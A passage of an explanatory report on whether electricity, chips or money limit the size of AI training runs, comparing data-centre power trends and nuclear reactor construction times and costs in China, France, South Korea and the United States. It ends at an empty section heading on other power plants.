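# Power construction in China and the United States and what it means for forecasts of AI training compute

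## How does electricity limit the size of a training run?

AI developers produce a model through a training run, a single very large computation on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The biggest data centres now need as much electricity as a city. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, in Indiana, can draw more than 1,000 megawatts, enough for San Diego. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and many of the public figures about them come from it. Electricity, chips or money can limit the size of a training run. China builds power plants and transmission lines faster and more cheaply than the United States does, and many people conclude that China will come to run the largest training runs, which follows only if electricity is the limit.

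### Power, energy and computing capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Engineers measure a data centre's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) and its energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW for 1,000 hours uses 1 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW serves around a million American homes. American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, an average draw of about 20 GW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. Comparisons between countries often use annual TWh, but GW matters more for a training run because the chips need full power in every hour they work, and surplus power at noon in April can't run them on an August evening.

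A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most power it can produce. Its capacity factor is its actual annual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A 1 GW reactor with a capacity factor of 90% yields about 7.9 TWh a year, and a 1 GW solar farm at 25% yields about 2.2 TWh. Firm capacity is the part of nameplate capacity that grid planners can count on at times of peak demand. It is most of the nameplate figure for a reactor or gas plant, but close to zero for a solar farm without batteries on a grid whose demand peaks after sunset. Figures for new nameplate capacity therefore need to be converted to annual output or firm capacity before they can be used to estimate how much power is available for AI training.

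A data centre's IT power is the electricity that its computing equipment draws. Total facility power also covers cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. To estimate peak facility power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other operators. A "gigawatt campus" in a press release often means total facility power at some future stage of building, which at those ratios would leave between 710 and 830 MW for the computers. Average consumption is lower still, typically 60 to 80% of a site's capacity, because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance.

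The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Analysts measure a site's computing capacity, the rate at which it can perform these operations, in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began to ship in 2022. One H100 can in theory perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest runs now use. Analysts add up the theoretical speed of every chip on a site and divide by the speed of one H100. The unit leaves out memory and networking, both of which affect how much useful work a chip does. EPRI estimates that training runs achieve 30 to 40% of theoretical speed.

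### The smallest of three amounts

The computing capacity that a company or a country can run at a given date is the smallest of these:

- the chips it can get, in H100e;
- its usable power, divided by the power that each H100e needs;
- its money, divided by what each H100e costs with its share of the building and equipment.

Usable power here means IT power that the developer can draw at its sites by that date. The input that supports the least compute is the binding constraint and sets the total. Suppose each H100e needs 1.25 kilowatts (kW) of IT power and costs $50,000, including buildings. The developer starts with 100,000 H100e of chips, 200 MW of usable power and $10 billion.

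| Case | Chips allow | Power allows | Money allows | Developer can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Twice the power | 100,000 | 320,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Twice the chips | 200,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Twice the chips and power | 200,000 | 320,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Doubling the power does not make the training run any larger. Doubling the chips adds 60,000 H100e instead of 100,000, because the developer then runs out of power. Similarly, a country's ability to build power plants affects a forecast only in years when power is the smallest of the three amounts.

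The rule is a simplification, because the inputs can partly substitute for one another. Money can buy gas turbines as well as chips. A developer with spare electricity but too few modern chips can run older chips, if it can get them, though they use more power for the same work. This matters for China, whose domestic chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

The Indiana site shows how the rule works. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the site held an estimated 818,000 H100e in October 2026, with 1,037 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $39.3 billion. That comes to 1.27 kW and about $48,000 per H100e. If the local utility offered Amazon another 500 MW but no more chips arrived, the site would still run 818,000 H100e. If another 400,000 H100e of the same chips arrived but the power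 stayed the same, they would sit unused. With a budget of $30 billion, Amazon could have built only about 624,000 H100e.

These figures do not show whether chips or power limit the New Carlisle site. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment or permits and then calculates the number of chips from the power, so the two estimates match whichever is in short supply. As a partial check, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI had already counted as operational. Finding out which was short would require evidence of chips sitting in warehouses, or of finished halls that had power but no chips.

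Power needed per H100e also varies considerably between sites, and the site with the most power does not have the most computing capacity. The last column below gives the power per H100e at four of the largest sites, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
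| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

New Carlisle ranks first by power but third by computing capacity. Its 1,037 MW would run about 1.2 million H100e if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, in Memphis. Efficiency also varies within New Carlisle. Its first seven buildings need about 1.33 kW per H100e, while the fourteen that Epoch AI expects to open there in March 2028, with Amazon's newer Trainium3 chips, should need about 0.96 kW.

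Of the three limits, money seems to constrain the leading American developers least at present. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and an August 2026 case study listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. That may change, since in June capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

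### How fast the largest sites grow

The record for computing capacity at a single site rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's trend, published in June 2026, is growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Record IT power grew more slowly, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, and Epoch AI fits growth of 2.3 times a year, or a doubling every ten months. Better chips account for the difference. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and combining that with the growth in power gives growth in computing capacity of about 3.2 times a year.

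Both trends are based on little data. The power trend comes from six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record. When Epoch AI shifted the dates and sizes of those records within their likely errors and refitted the trend, estimated growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. A similar analysis of computing capacity gave a range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

If the trends continue, a site in January 2028 would have 5.2 million H100e and about 3.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI expects the sites now being built to have less. It projects that Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, will reach about 1.7 GW that January, New Carlisle 1.9 GW in March, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin 2.3 GW in May, each about half the power that the trend would give it. A separate trend line fitted to the planned sites grows only 1.5 times a year, though Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence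 of a slowdown.

The June projection looks better on computing capacity. It puts Hyperion at 3.7 million H100e in January 2028 and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 3.5 million in November 2027. The Cedar Rapids figure is hard to reconcile with later power data, which give the site 1,133 MW on the same date. That implies 0.32 kW per H100e, well under half of what Colossus 2 needs. Chips may improve that much by then, but an outdated estimate seems at least as likely.

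The data don't show whether planned power is falling short because the American grid is failing to keep up or for other reasons. The largest site's computing power has grown faster than that of all AI chips sold worldwide, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The largest site has therefore taken a rising share of the world's chips, and that cannot continue for many years, whatever happens to the grid. Companies may also prefer several large sites to one enormous one.

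The range for 2030 is wide. Two more years of trend growth would bring the record to about 57 million H100e and 18 GW in January 2030. That is nearly three times the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025, which came to about 20 million H100e. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site of that size would cost close to $700 billion. If the record instead grew by a factor of 1.5 a year from Fairwater's 2.3 GW, it would reach about 4.4 GW. Reaching 18 GW would require chip production and investment on a very large scale, as well as power.

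### From the largest site to the largest run

EPRI's white paper, which Epoch AI helped to write, forecasts the power of individual runs instead of sites. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025, and EPRI projects that they will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. These figures are for total facility power, so the 2030 range corresponds to roughly 3 to 13 GW of IT power. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives similar figures of up to 1 GW at one location by 2028 and up to 8 GW by 2030.

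The method behind EPRI's range is a short piece of arithmetic. A run needs more power if it uses more operations, and less if it lasts longer or its chips are more efficient. So

growth in power = growth in operations ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency).

In recent years, the number of operations in a training run has grown by a factor of about 4 a year, the length of runs by 1.26 and energy efficiency by up to 1.4, so power has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. EPRI expects power to grow somewhat faster, by a factor of about 2.6 a year, because run lengths cannot keep growing as quickly. Many runs already last around 100 days. Earlier research that EPRI draws on found that a run of more than 14 or 15 months makes no sense, since a competitor who started later on better hardware would finish at the same time with a better model. EPRI therefore assumes that durations will grow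 by only 10 to 20% a year and that developers will have to make up the difference with bigger clusters.

EPRI's forecast assumes that operations keep growing 4.2-fold each year, though EPRI says growth at that pace must slow at some point, almost certainly by the 2030s. If shorter runs led developers to accept slower growth in operations, the power figures would be lower. The forecast also covers only the power developers would want. EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it, and is unsure that a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030.

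A company can split a data centre among many jobs or customers instead of using the whole site for one training run, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes. EPRI expects some companies to build larger sites than they need in order to keep their options open. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's records of individual models up to August 2026. The largest documented run so far draws just over 100 MW, about a tenth of the capacity of the largest site. This gap is partly due to a delay in reporting, since developers publish details of a run months after it starts, if at all.

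If Anthropic devoted all of New Carlisle to one run for 100 days, at 35% of theoretical speed, the run would total roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about twelve times EPRI's estimate for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. With cooling included and every machine at full power, the run would use about 3 TWh. New Carlisle's total facility power, about 1.2 GW, is already within the range that EPRI forecast for the largest run of 2028. The United States therefore has a suitable site for a run of that size two years early, but a developer would still have to choose to use the whole site for one run.

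### State capacity and the argument about China

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do. In an influential 1984 account, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a state's despotic power, meaning what its rulers can decide without negotiating with anyone, from its infrastructural power, meaning its ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its territory. Francis Fukuyama's 2013 article *What Is Governance?* considered four ways to measure a bureaucracy: its procedures, its resources and professional skill, its results, and its autonomy from politicians. It rejected results because they depend on much besides the government. Only one part of state capacity directly matters for training compute, which is the ability to get power plants and lines built on time and at reasonable cost. Fukuyama's objection applies here too. A country may build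 a lot of power because demand is growing fast or because its construction firms are good, and we can't identify the cause from the gigawatts alone.

Observers disagree about how much this ability matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that power would become the tightest limit on the largest clusters. He warned that the United States could be outbuilt by China, which had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, citing cheaper electricity and lighter regulation. He softened the remark soon afterwards, and his company has an interest in selling chips to China. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) reports the same warning from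 AI companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming harder to deal with. Others think that chips matter more. Four researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people believe, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks data centres could get around slow grid connections by using on-site generators. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a modest American lead even if the United States enforces its chip sanctions badly, with 15 to 20% of the world's computing capacity held by the leading American project and 10% by a single Chinese national one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, although the region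 has abundant electricity.

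## What do the nuclear programmes of China, France, South Korea and the United States show?

People who argue that China builds power plants better than the United States usually start with nuclear reactors. A reactor costs billions of dollars, needs thousands of skilled workers and has to satisfy a safety regulator at every stage, so bad management does more damage than it would on a solar farm. Records by country also go back to the 1960s. The two most important measures are construction time and overnight cost. Construction time runs from the first concrete for the reactor building to the first power sent to the grid. Overnight cost is the cost per kilowatt if the plant were built in one night, and so excludes interest.

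### Build times and costs

American utilities built their 1960s reactors in 40 to 60 months, for about $1,000 per kW in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Overnight costs reached nearly $11,000 per kW for plants completed after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. These figures come from Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute that draws on a data set Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. Results varied widely even in the worst years. St Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of its generation, took six years and cost $3,100 per kW, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

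American utilities started no new reactors for three decades after the accident. Two projects followed, each with a pair of AP1000 reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Georgia Power and its partners finished Vogtle 3 and 4, the only reactors that any American company has both started and completed this century. Each took about ten years from first concrete in 2013. Together they cost about $35 billion for 2,228 MW, or $15,700 per kW, against an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke puts the overnight cost at $10,800 per kW in 2023 dollars, or $7,730 in 2010 dollars.

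France did much better at first. EDF, the state-controlled utility, built its 900 MW series through the late 1970s and early 1980s in 65 to 90 months per reactor, and costs rose only modestly from one reactor to the next. Costs jumped when EDF moved to larger and more complex models. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) gives the overnight cost of the 58 reactors EDF built before the present generation as €73 billion or €83 billion, depending on whether some engineering costs are included. These reactors total about 61 GW, so the average was €1,200 to €1,350 per kW. The 900 MW series cost less than this average.

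EDF started building its next reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, in 2007 and planned to finish it by 2012. It reached the grid at the end of 2024, 17 years after construction began, according to the German safety organisation GRS. EDF's cost estimate, excluding interest, rose from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion, or about €8,100 per kW.

EDF plans six reactors of a simplified type, the EPR2, at three existing sites, and intends to start construction in 2027. Its estimate for the six has risen from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion and then to €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, an increase of 41% before construction has started on any of them (World Nuclear News, *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns*, 2026). The latest figure is about €7,300 per kW for roughly 10 GW, not much below the cost per kW of Flamanville 3. The French government let EDF begin preparing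 the second site, Gravelines, in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). Deye (2026), in *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, expected a final investment decision by the end of the year.

South Korea's reactor construction costs fell for 25 years. Its first reactor, Kori 1, was imported from Westinghouse. Construction started in 1972 and cost about $3,500 per kW in 2010 dollars. Hanbit 5 and 6, started in 1997, cost about half as much, at $1,690. Four later reactors of a larger design, the APR-1400, cost $1,762 to $2,061. Pielke reports that they took 72 to 79 months to build, compared with 50 to 58 for the reactors just before them. He attributes part of the delay to a 2012 scandal over false safety certificates for parts.

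The actual delays were longer, because the data on these four reactors came from the Korean utility in 2014, before any of them was running. Construction of Shin-Hanul 1 started in July 2012, and the reactor first sent power to the grid in June 2022. That is almost ten years, as long as Vogtle took.

China began by importing reactors. Daya Bay, a French-designed plant near Hong Kong that started construction in 1987, cost about $5,180 per kW in 2020 dollars. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected costs plant by plant for *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, a comment in *Nature*, and found that Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five to six years, about half the time French or American builders take.

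Pielke estimates from the same data that the newest Chinese reactors, which use a domestic design called Hualong One, cost about $1,300 per kW. That looks too low. In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a talk at Harvard, Liu gave about $2,000 for a Hualong One and a range of $1,800 to $2,500 for Chinese nuclear power today. Recent budgets are consistent with that range. According to World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones* (2026), the owners of Changjiang 3 and 4 put the cost of the pair at 40 billion yuan, and the six reactors planned at Taipingling will cost more than 120 billion. Each reactor has a gross capacity of about 1.2 GW, so both budgets come to about 16,700 yuan per kW, or almost $2,500, including interest.

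Recent build times also fit the published range. Changjiang 3 sent its first power to the grid on 1 August 2026, 64 months after first concrete. Taipingling 2 took a little under six years and Taipingling 1 a little over six. Build times for 2012 to 2021 averaged six years in China and about nine worldwide, according to *China's Nuclear Capacity Rises 87% in a Decade* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI on an American government analysis.

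| Reactors | Construction time (months) | Overnight cost per kW |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960s | 40–60 | about $1,000 (2010 dollars) |
| United States, late 1970s | 150–200, some over 250 | up to nearly $11,000 (2010 dollars) |
| United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 | about 120 | $7,730 (2010 dollars) |
| France, 900 MW series | 65–90 | under €1,350 (2010 euros) |
| France, Flamanville 3 | about 204 | about €8,100 (2015 euros) |
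| South Korea, Hanbit 5 and 6 | 50–58 | $1,690 (2010 dollars) |
| South Korea, APR-1400s started 2008–2013 | 72–79 in the 2014 data, almost 120 for Shin-Hanul 1 | $1,762–2,061 (2010 dollars) |
| China, Daya Bay | about 72 | $5,180 (2020 dollars) |
| China, Hualong Ones connected in 2026 | 64–74 | about $2,000 (2020 dollars) |

Prices in the United States rose by almost a fifth between 2010 and 2020. Adjusted for that inflation, Vogtle cost between four and five times as much per kilowatt as a Hualong One.

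### How many reactors China is building

In September 2026 China had 64 operable reactors with a capacity of 64 GW and another 37 under construction, totalling about 42 GW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. It passed France in August to rank second behind the United States, which has 96.9 GW. Nine of the ten reactors that started construction worldwide in 2025 were in China, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026); the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) lists eleven starts, also with nine in China. The United States had no commercial reactor under construction in spring 2026, though its regulator issued a construction permit for a small reactor in Tennessee in September, World Nuclear News reported.

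The State Council, China's cabinet, approves new reactors in batches. It approved 46 between 2019 and 2024 and ten more in April 2025, according to Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. It approved another eight on 31 July 2026, according to World Nuclear News's *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). Six of the eight are Hualong Ones. The other two are Guohe Ones, a larger design, and are the first of that design approved for series construction.

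China approves far more reactors than it completes. It has added 27.3 GW of nuclear capacity since 2016, or less than 3 GW a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). It connected two reactors to the grid in 2025 and two more in the first half of 2026, according to Green's *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026). It had connected another two by the start of August. The state broadcaster CGTN announced in *125 GW* (2026) that China led the world in installed nuclear capacity, but the 125 GW includes 36 reactors under construction and 16 that had only received approval.

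### Why the records differ

**Rules that change during construction.** If a regulator tightens the standard for pipe supports, for example, the owner of a half-built plant has to redesign them, replace those that fail and inspect the new ones, while still paying crews who are waiting to start the next stage. The extra work and idle labour raise the overnight cost, and the delay adds interest.

The US nuclear regulator increased the number of its guides on design and construction from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and often applied the changes to plants already under construction. A 1971 court decision over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland led to new requirements for 88 reactors. Reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

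*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how the money was spent. It divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the cost increase, although the reactor was nominally the same. One would expect this if engineers were redoing designs and supervisors were overseeing rework. Regulation was probably not the whole cause, however. Costs were already climbing before 1979, and utilities had made 40% of their cancellations by then, according to Koomey and colleagues. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of the containment building, the concrete and steel shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules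 explained only part of that increase.

China faced a similar shock in 2011, when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan while China had many reactors under construction. China put most of the new safety features into designs it started later. According to Liu, the costs of the domestic models already under construction stayed relatively low.

The countries differed in how often they repeated a design. Four American companies sold dozens of different designs to many utilities, so almost every plant was a first attempt. South Korea settled on one standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. France was in between, and its costs were stable within each model but jumped when it changed models.

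The evidence that repetition makes reactors cheaper is weak. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four American designs with more than 8 GW of capacity each. Costs rose within every design, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Across all 107 American plants in their data, the cost more than doubled each time cumulative capacity doubled. Plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, which may explain part of the increase. Liu found little learning in China either. One of the two main domestic models showed no significant fall in cost with experience. The other showed some, but Liu couldn't separate it from the effects of cheaper parts and of building more units at once. The second reactor of a pair took no less time to build than the first. Construction firms got faster at the concrete structure as they gained experience, but installation firms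 got slower at fitting the equipment, which changes more between models.

Vogtle is a partial exception, since unit 4 cost less than unit 3, but two reactors are weak evidence for the much larger savings that Pielke expects from a series of ten. Repeating a design seems to prevent cost increases more reliably than it lowers costs.

**Domestic components.** Liu and colleagues think Chinese costs fell mainly because domestic components replaced imports. Until 2005, China imported reactors while its own firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. By 2010, Chinese manufacturers were also making the parts most important to safety. Some Chinese components, such as tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as the imports they replaced. Across Chinese plants, the overnight cost falls steadily as the domestic share of the contracts rises.

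Part of that relationship may be an artefact. The companies calculate the domestic share from the value of their contracts, so an expensive foreign contract both raises a plant's cost and lowers its domestic share. The price differences for individual parts don't have this problem, so they are better evidence. The savings also depend on where the plant is. A Hualong One in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported reactors, costs twice as much as one in China.

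Building reactors domestically doesn't always save money. In the 1980s France replaced the American design it had been using with a more complicated national one, and its costs rose.

**State-backed buyers.** EDF ordered all of France's reactors, and the state-owned utility Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power ordered South Korea's, so lessons from one project were available to the next. In China, three state-owned groups develop most of the reactors, and the two largest, CNNC and CGN, used different technical standards for years. They began to align them in 2017 and have still not finished, according to Yicai Global's *China Takes Steps to Speed Up Third-Generation Nuclear Power Rollout* (2026). But all three groups answer to one government that sets targets years ahead, and Nye reports that no reactor has been dropped after the State Council approved it. Steady orders give equipment makers a reason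 to invest in factories and staff.

Some of this speed depends on the political system. Local protests stopped nuclear projects in Jiangmen in 2013 and Lianyungang in 2016. Nye writes that the authorities have since prevented large protests, and that citizens have no institutional way to challenge such projects.

**Cheap finance.** Interest does not appear in the overnight cost, but owners still have to pay it. If an owner spends money evenly over *T* years and borrows at an annual rate *r*, then

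total cost ÷ overnight cost = ((1 + r)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + r)).

Chinese state-owned developers borrow at 3 to 4%, according to Liu. At 3.5%, interest adds about 10% to the overnight cost of a plant built in five and a half years, the Chinese build time. At 8% over ten years, it adds about 50%, close to the 45% gap between Vogtle's total cost and Pielke's overnight figure. Faster construction and lower interest rates contribute about equally to the difference. Building in five and a half years at 8% would reduce the added interest to about 24%, and borrowing at 3.5% over ten years would reduce it to about 19%. The French government also plans to reduce interest costs, with a subsidised loan for 60% of the EPR2 programme.

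An American energy department report that Pielke cites attributes Vogtle's overruns to four problems. Between 40 and 80% of some components failed their tests, the factory-built modules arrived late and incomplete, construction began before engineers had finished the design, and the workforce had no recent experience after a thirty-year break. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity in recent American plants has been up to thirteen times lower than the industry expected. Flamanville 3 was likewise the first reactor that France had connected to the grid since 1999. Chinese builders have had no such break, and South Korean builders had none until recently. If steady work mainly preserves skills rather than improving them, that may also explain why Liu found so little learning in China.

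With four countries and six causes that tend to occur together, nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributed. France comes closest to a test, because much about its programme stayed the same. EDF, its state-backed utility, built the 900 MW series in under eight years per reactor and then took 17 years over Flamanville 3. A central buyer was therefore not enough to prevent failure. By 2007, EDF had a new and more complex design and crews who had not started a reactor for well over a decade. South Korea also had one state-owned utility and a standard design, and its build times still doubled after it changed to a larger model and uncovered false paperwork. It is therefore risky to treat China's present record as a fixed feature of its government.

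### How far the cost figures can be trusted

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They concluded that "there is no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology". Earlier research had been almost entirely about the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. With more countries in the data, the United States looked like an outlier, and South Korea's costs had fallen.

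Koomey and colleagues objected to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest, because interest is a large part of what owners pay for a reactor and grows with every year of delay. They also pointed out that Lovering and her co-authors had not released their data. The South Korean figures came from the country's own utility and had not been independently audited, and South Korea was the only country where costs had fallen in the modern era. The French figures came from the state auditor but left out €10 billion of engineering and pre-operating costs. Including those costs and interest would raise the French total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

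Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, most of them at the University of Sussex, made similar criticisms in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They found that the 2016 article gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, although the country had only 24 in 2014. Some of the costs were therefore probably estimates for unfinished plants. Shin-Hanul 1 eventually took ten years to build, which supports this suspicion. They also argued that a falling cost trend can hide a high starting point. At about $2,000 per kW, the latest South Korean reactors were no cheaper than many that other countries had started in the 1970s. In their own sample of 180 reactors, whose costs they could check against public sources, 97% went over budget, and the median overrun was 65%.

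The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers the data for download, which resolves the complaint about secrecy but not the one about audits. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether cost escalation is "inherent". One well-documented country where costs stayed flat would show that it isn't inevitable, and the French 900 MW series comes close even after corrections. The critics are right that the evidence for falling costs is much weaker, because it depends on figures from the South Korean utility and, since 2016, on Chinese figures.

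The objection to overnight cost strengthens the case for China, because leaving out interest hides much of the cost of slow construction, and the United States builds more slowly. Vogtle's overnight cost was between four and five times that of a Hualong One, and its cost with interest was about six times as high.

The Chinese figures are the hardest to check. Liu says audited costs are basically impossible to get in any country. He collected his figures from news reports, industry reports, statistical yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that Chinese developers file with the government. He then removed interest at an assumed rate of 3.5%, converted the rest to 2020 dollars and assigned the same cost to both reactors of a pair. Liu tried to use final costs, but developers file some of the assessments before construction starts, so a few of his figures may be budgets. The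 difference can be large, as at Taishan, where the two French-designed reactors cost 85 billion yuan against an initial 50 billion.

One rough check is to compare budgets from separate sources. The eight reactors that China approved in July 2026 will cost more than 170 billion yuan according to Global Times' *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects* (2026), and 160 billion according to China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026), which cites the business magazine Caixin. For about 10 GW, that is 15,500 to 17,000 yuan per kW, similar to the costs at Changjiang and Taipingling. But the sources could all be repeating the developers' own numbers.

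The other check uses national spending. According to Nye, China invested 161 billion yuan in nuclear construction in 2025. It had 34 to 42 GW under construction during the year, depending on the date and the measure of capacity. If each plant takes five and a half years to build and spending is spread evenly over that time, the cost is 21,000 to 26,000 yuan per kW, a quarter to a half more than the budgets. This estimate is more likely too high than too low, because some of the money probably went to preparing sites for reactors that had not officially started. Even the top of the range, about $3,900 per kW, is a quarter of what Vogtle cost.

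Construction times are much easier to verify than costs. Each country reports the dates of first concrete and grid connection to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a five-year delay could not be hidden. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that independently verified costs for East Asia were largely missing, but they accepted that China, Japan and South Korea have built faster than the world median since 1990. The evidence that China builds quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it builds cheaply, and speed matters more for forecasts of training compute.

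### When new reactors would deliver power

A reactor that starts construction in 2027 and takes five to six years to build delivers its first power in 2032 or 2033. In September 2026, CGN presented an improved design, Hualong One 2.0, with a construction target of 54 months. A reactor started in 2027 could deliver power between mid-2031 and mid-2032 if it met that target, but no new design in China has met such a target at the first attempt. There is little room to build faster, because the maker of the main equipment expects to need just over 40 months for its part alone.

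In China, approval comes well before first concrete. The State Council approved Taipingling 3 and 4 in December 2023, and builders poured first concrete for them 18 and 29 months later. If the gap is as long for the eight reactors it approved in July 2026, construction will start in 2028 and the reactors will begin delivering power in 2033 or 2034.

Ten Hualong One reactors have a net capacity of about 11 GW. At a capacity factor of 90%, they supply about 10 GW of steady power, enough for eight sites the size of New Carlisle. If China keeps starting construction of ten a year, it will add that much every year from the early 2030s.

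China's nuclear growth over the next few years depends on reactors that are already under construction. On 31 July 2025 China had 57 GW operable and 34 GW under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*. A reactor started after that date would have to be built as quickly as Changjiang 3, which took 64 months, to reach the grid by the end of 2030. The total of 91 GW is therefore a reasonable forecast for the end of 2030, or a few gigawatts more on the gross measure that Chinese officials use. The government's goal is 110 GW by 2030, which China will probably reach a year or two late. From September 2026 to the end of 2030, nuclear capacity would grow by about 27 GW, which would supply about 24 GW of steady power. That is slightly more than all American data centres drew in 2023, but China's whole economy will share it, and nuclear plants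 supply only about 5% of the country's electricity.

American companies can get a little nuclear power sooner by reopening closed plants than by building new ones. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports that Microsoft has a contract for 0.8 GW from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, due in late 2027, and that Google has one for 0.6 GW from Duane Arnold in Iowa, due in 2029. The new small reactors that technology companies have ordered are due in the 2030s. If construction of a large American reactor began in 2027 and took as long as Vogtle's, the reactor would start delivering power in 2037.

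EPRI's forecasts for the largest training runs end in 2030. No reactor that any of the four countries starts building from now on will supply power before then.

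## How fast does each country add other power plants and transmission lines?

Reactors supply so little of China's electricity that most of its advantage in building power has to come from other plants. China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, 488 TWh more than the year before and 2.4 times as much as the United States. These figures come from the annual report of the China Electricity Council, the official association of Chinese power companies. The report appears in Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), a machine translation that gets the council's name wrong. American output rose 2.8% to a record 4,430 TWh, according to Peterson (2026), *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*. China's growth equals 56 GW of continuous power, and America's equals 14 GW.

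### One year's additions as steady output

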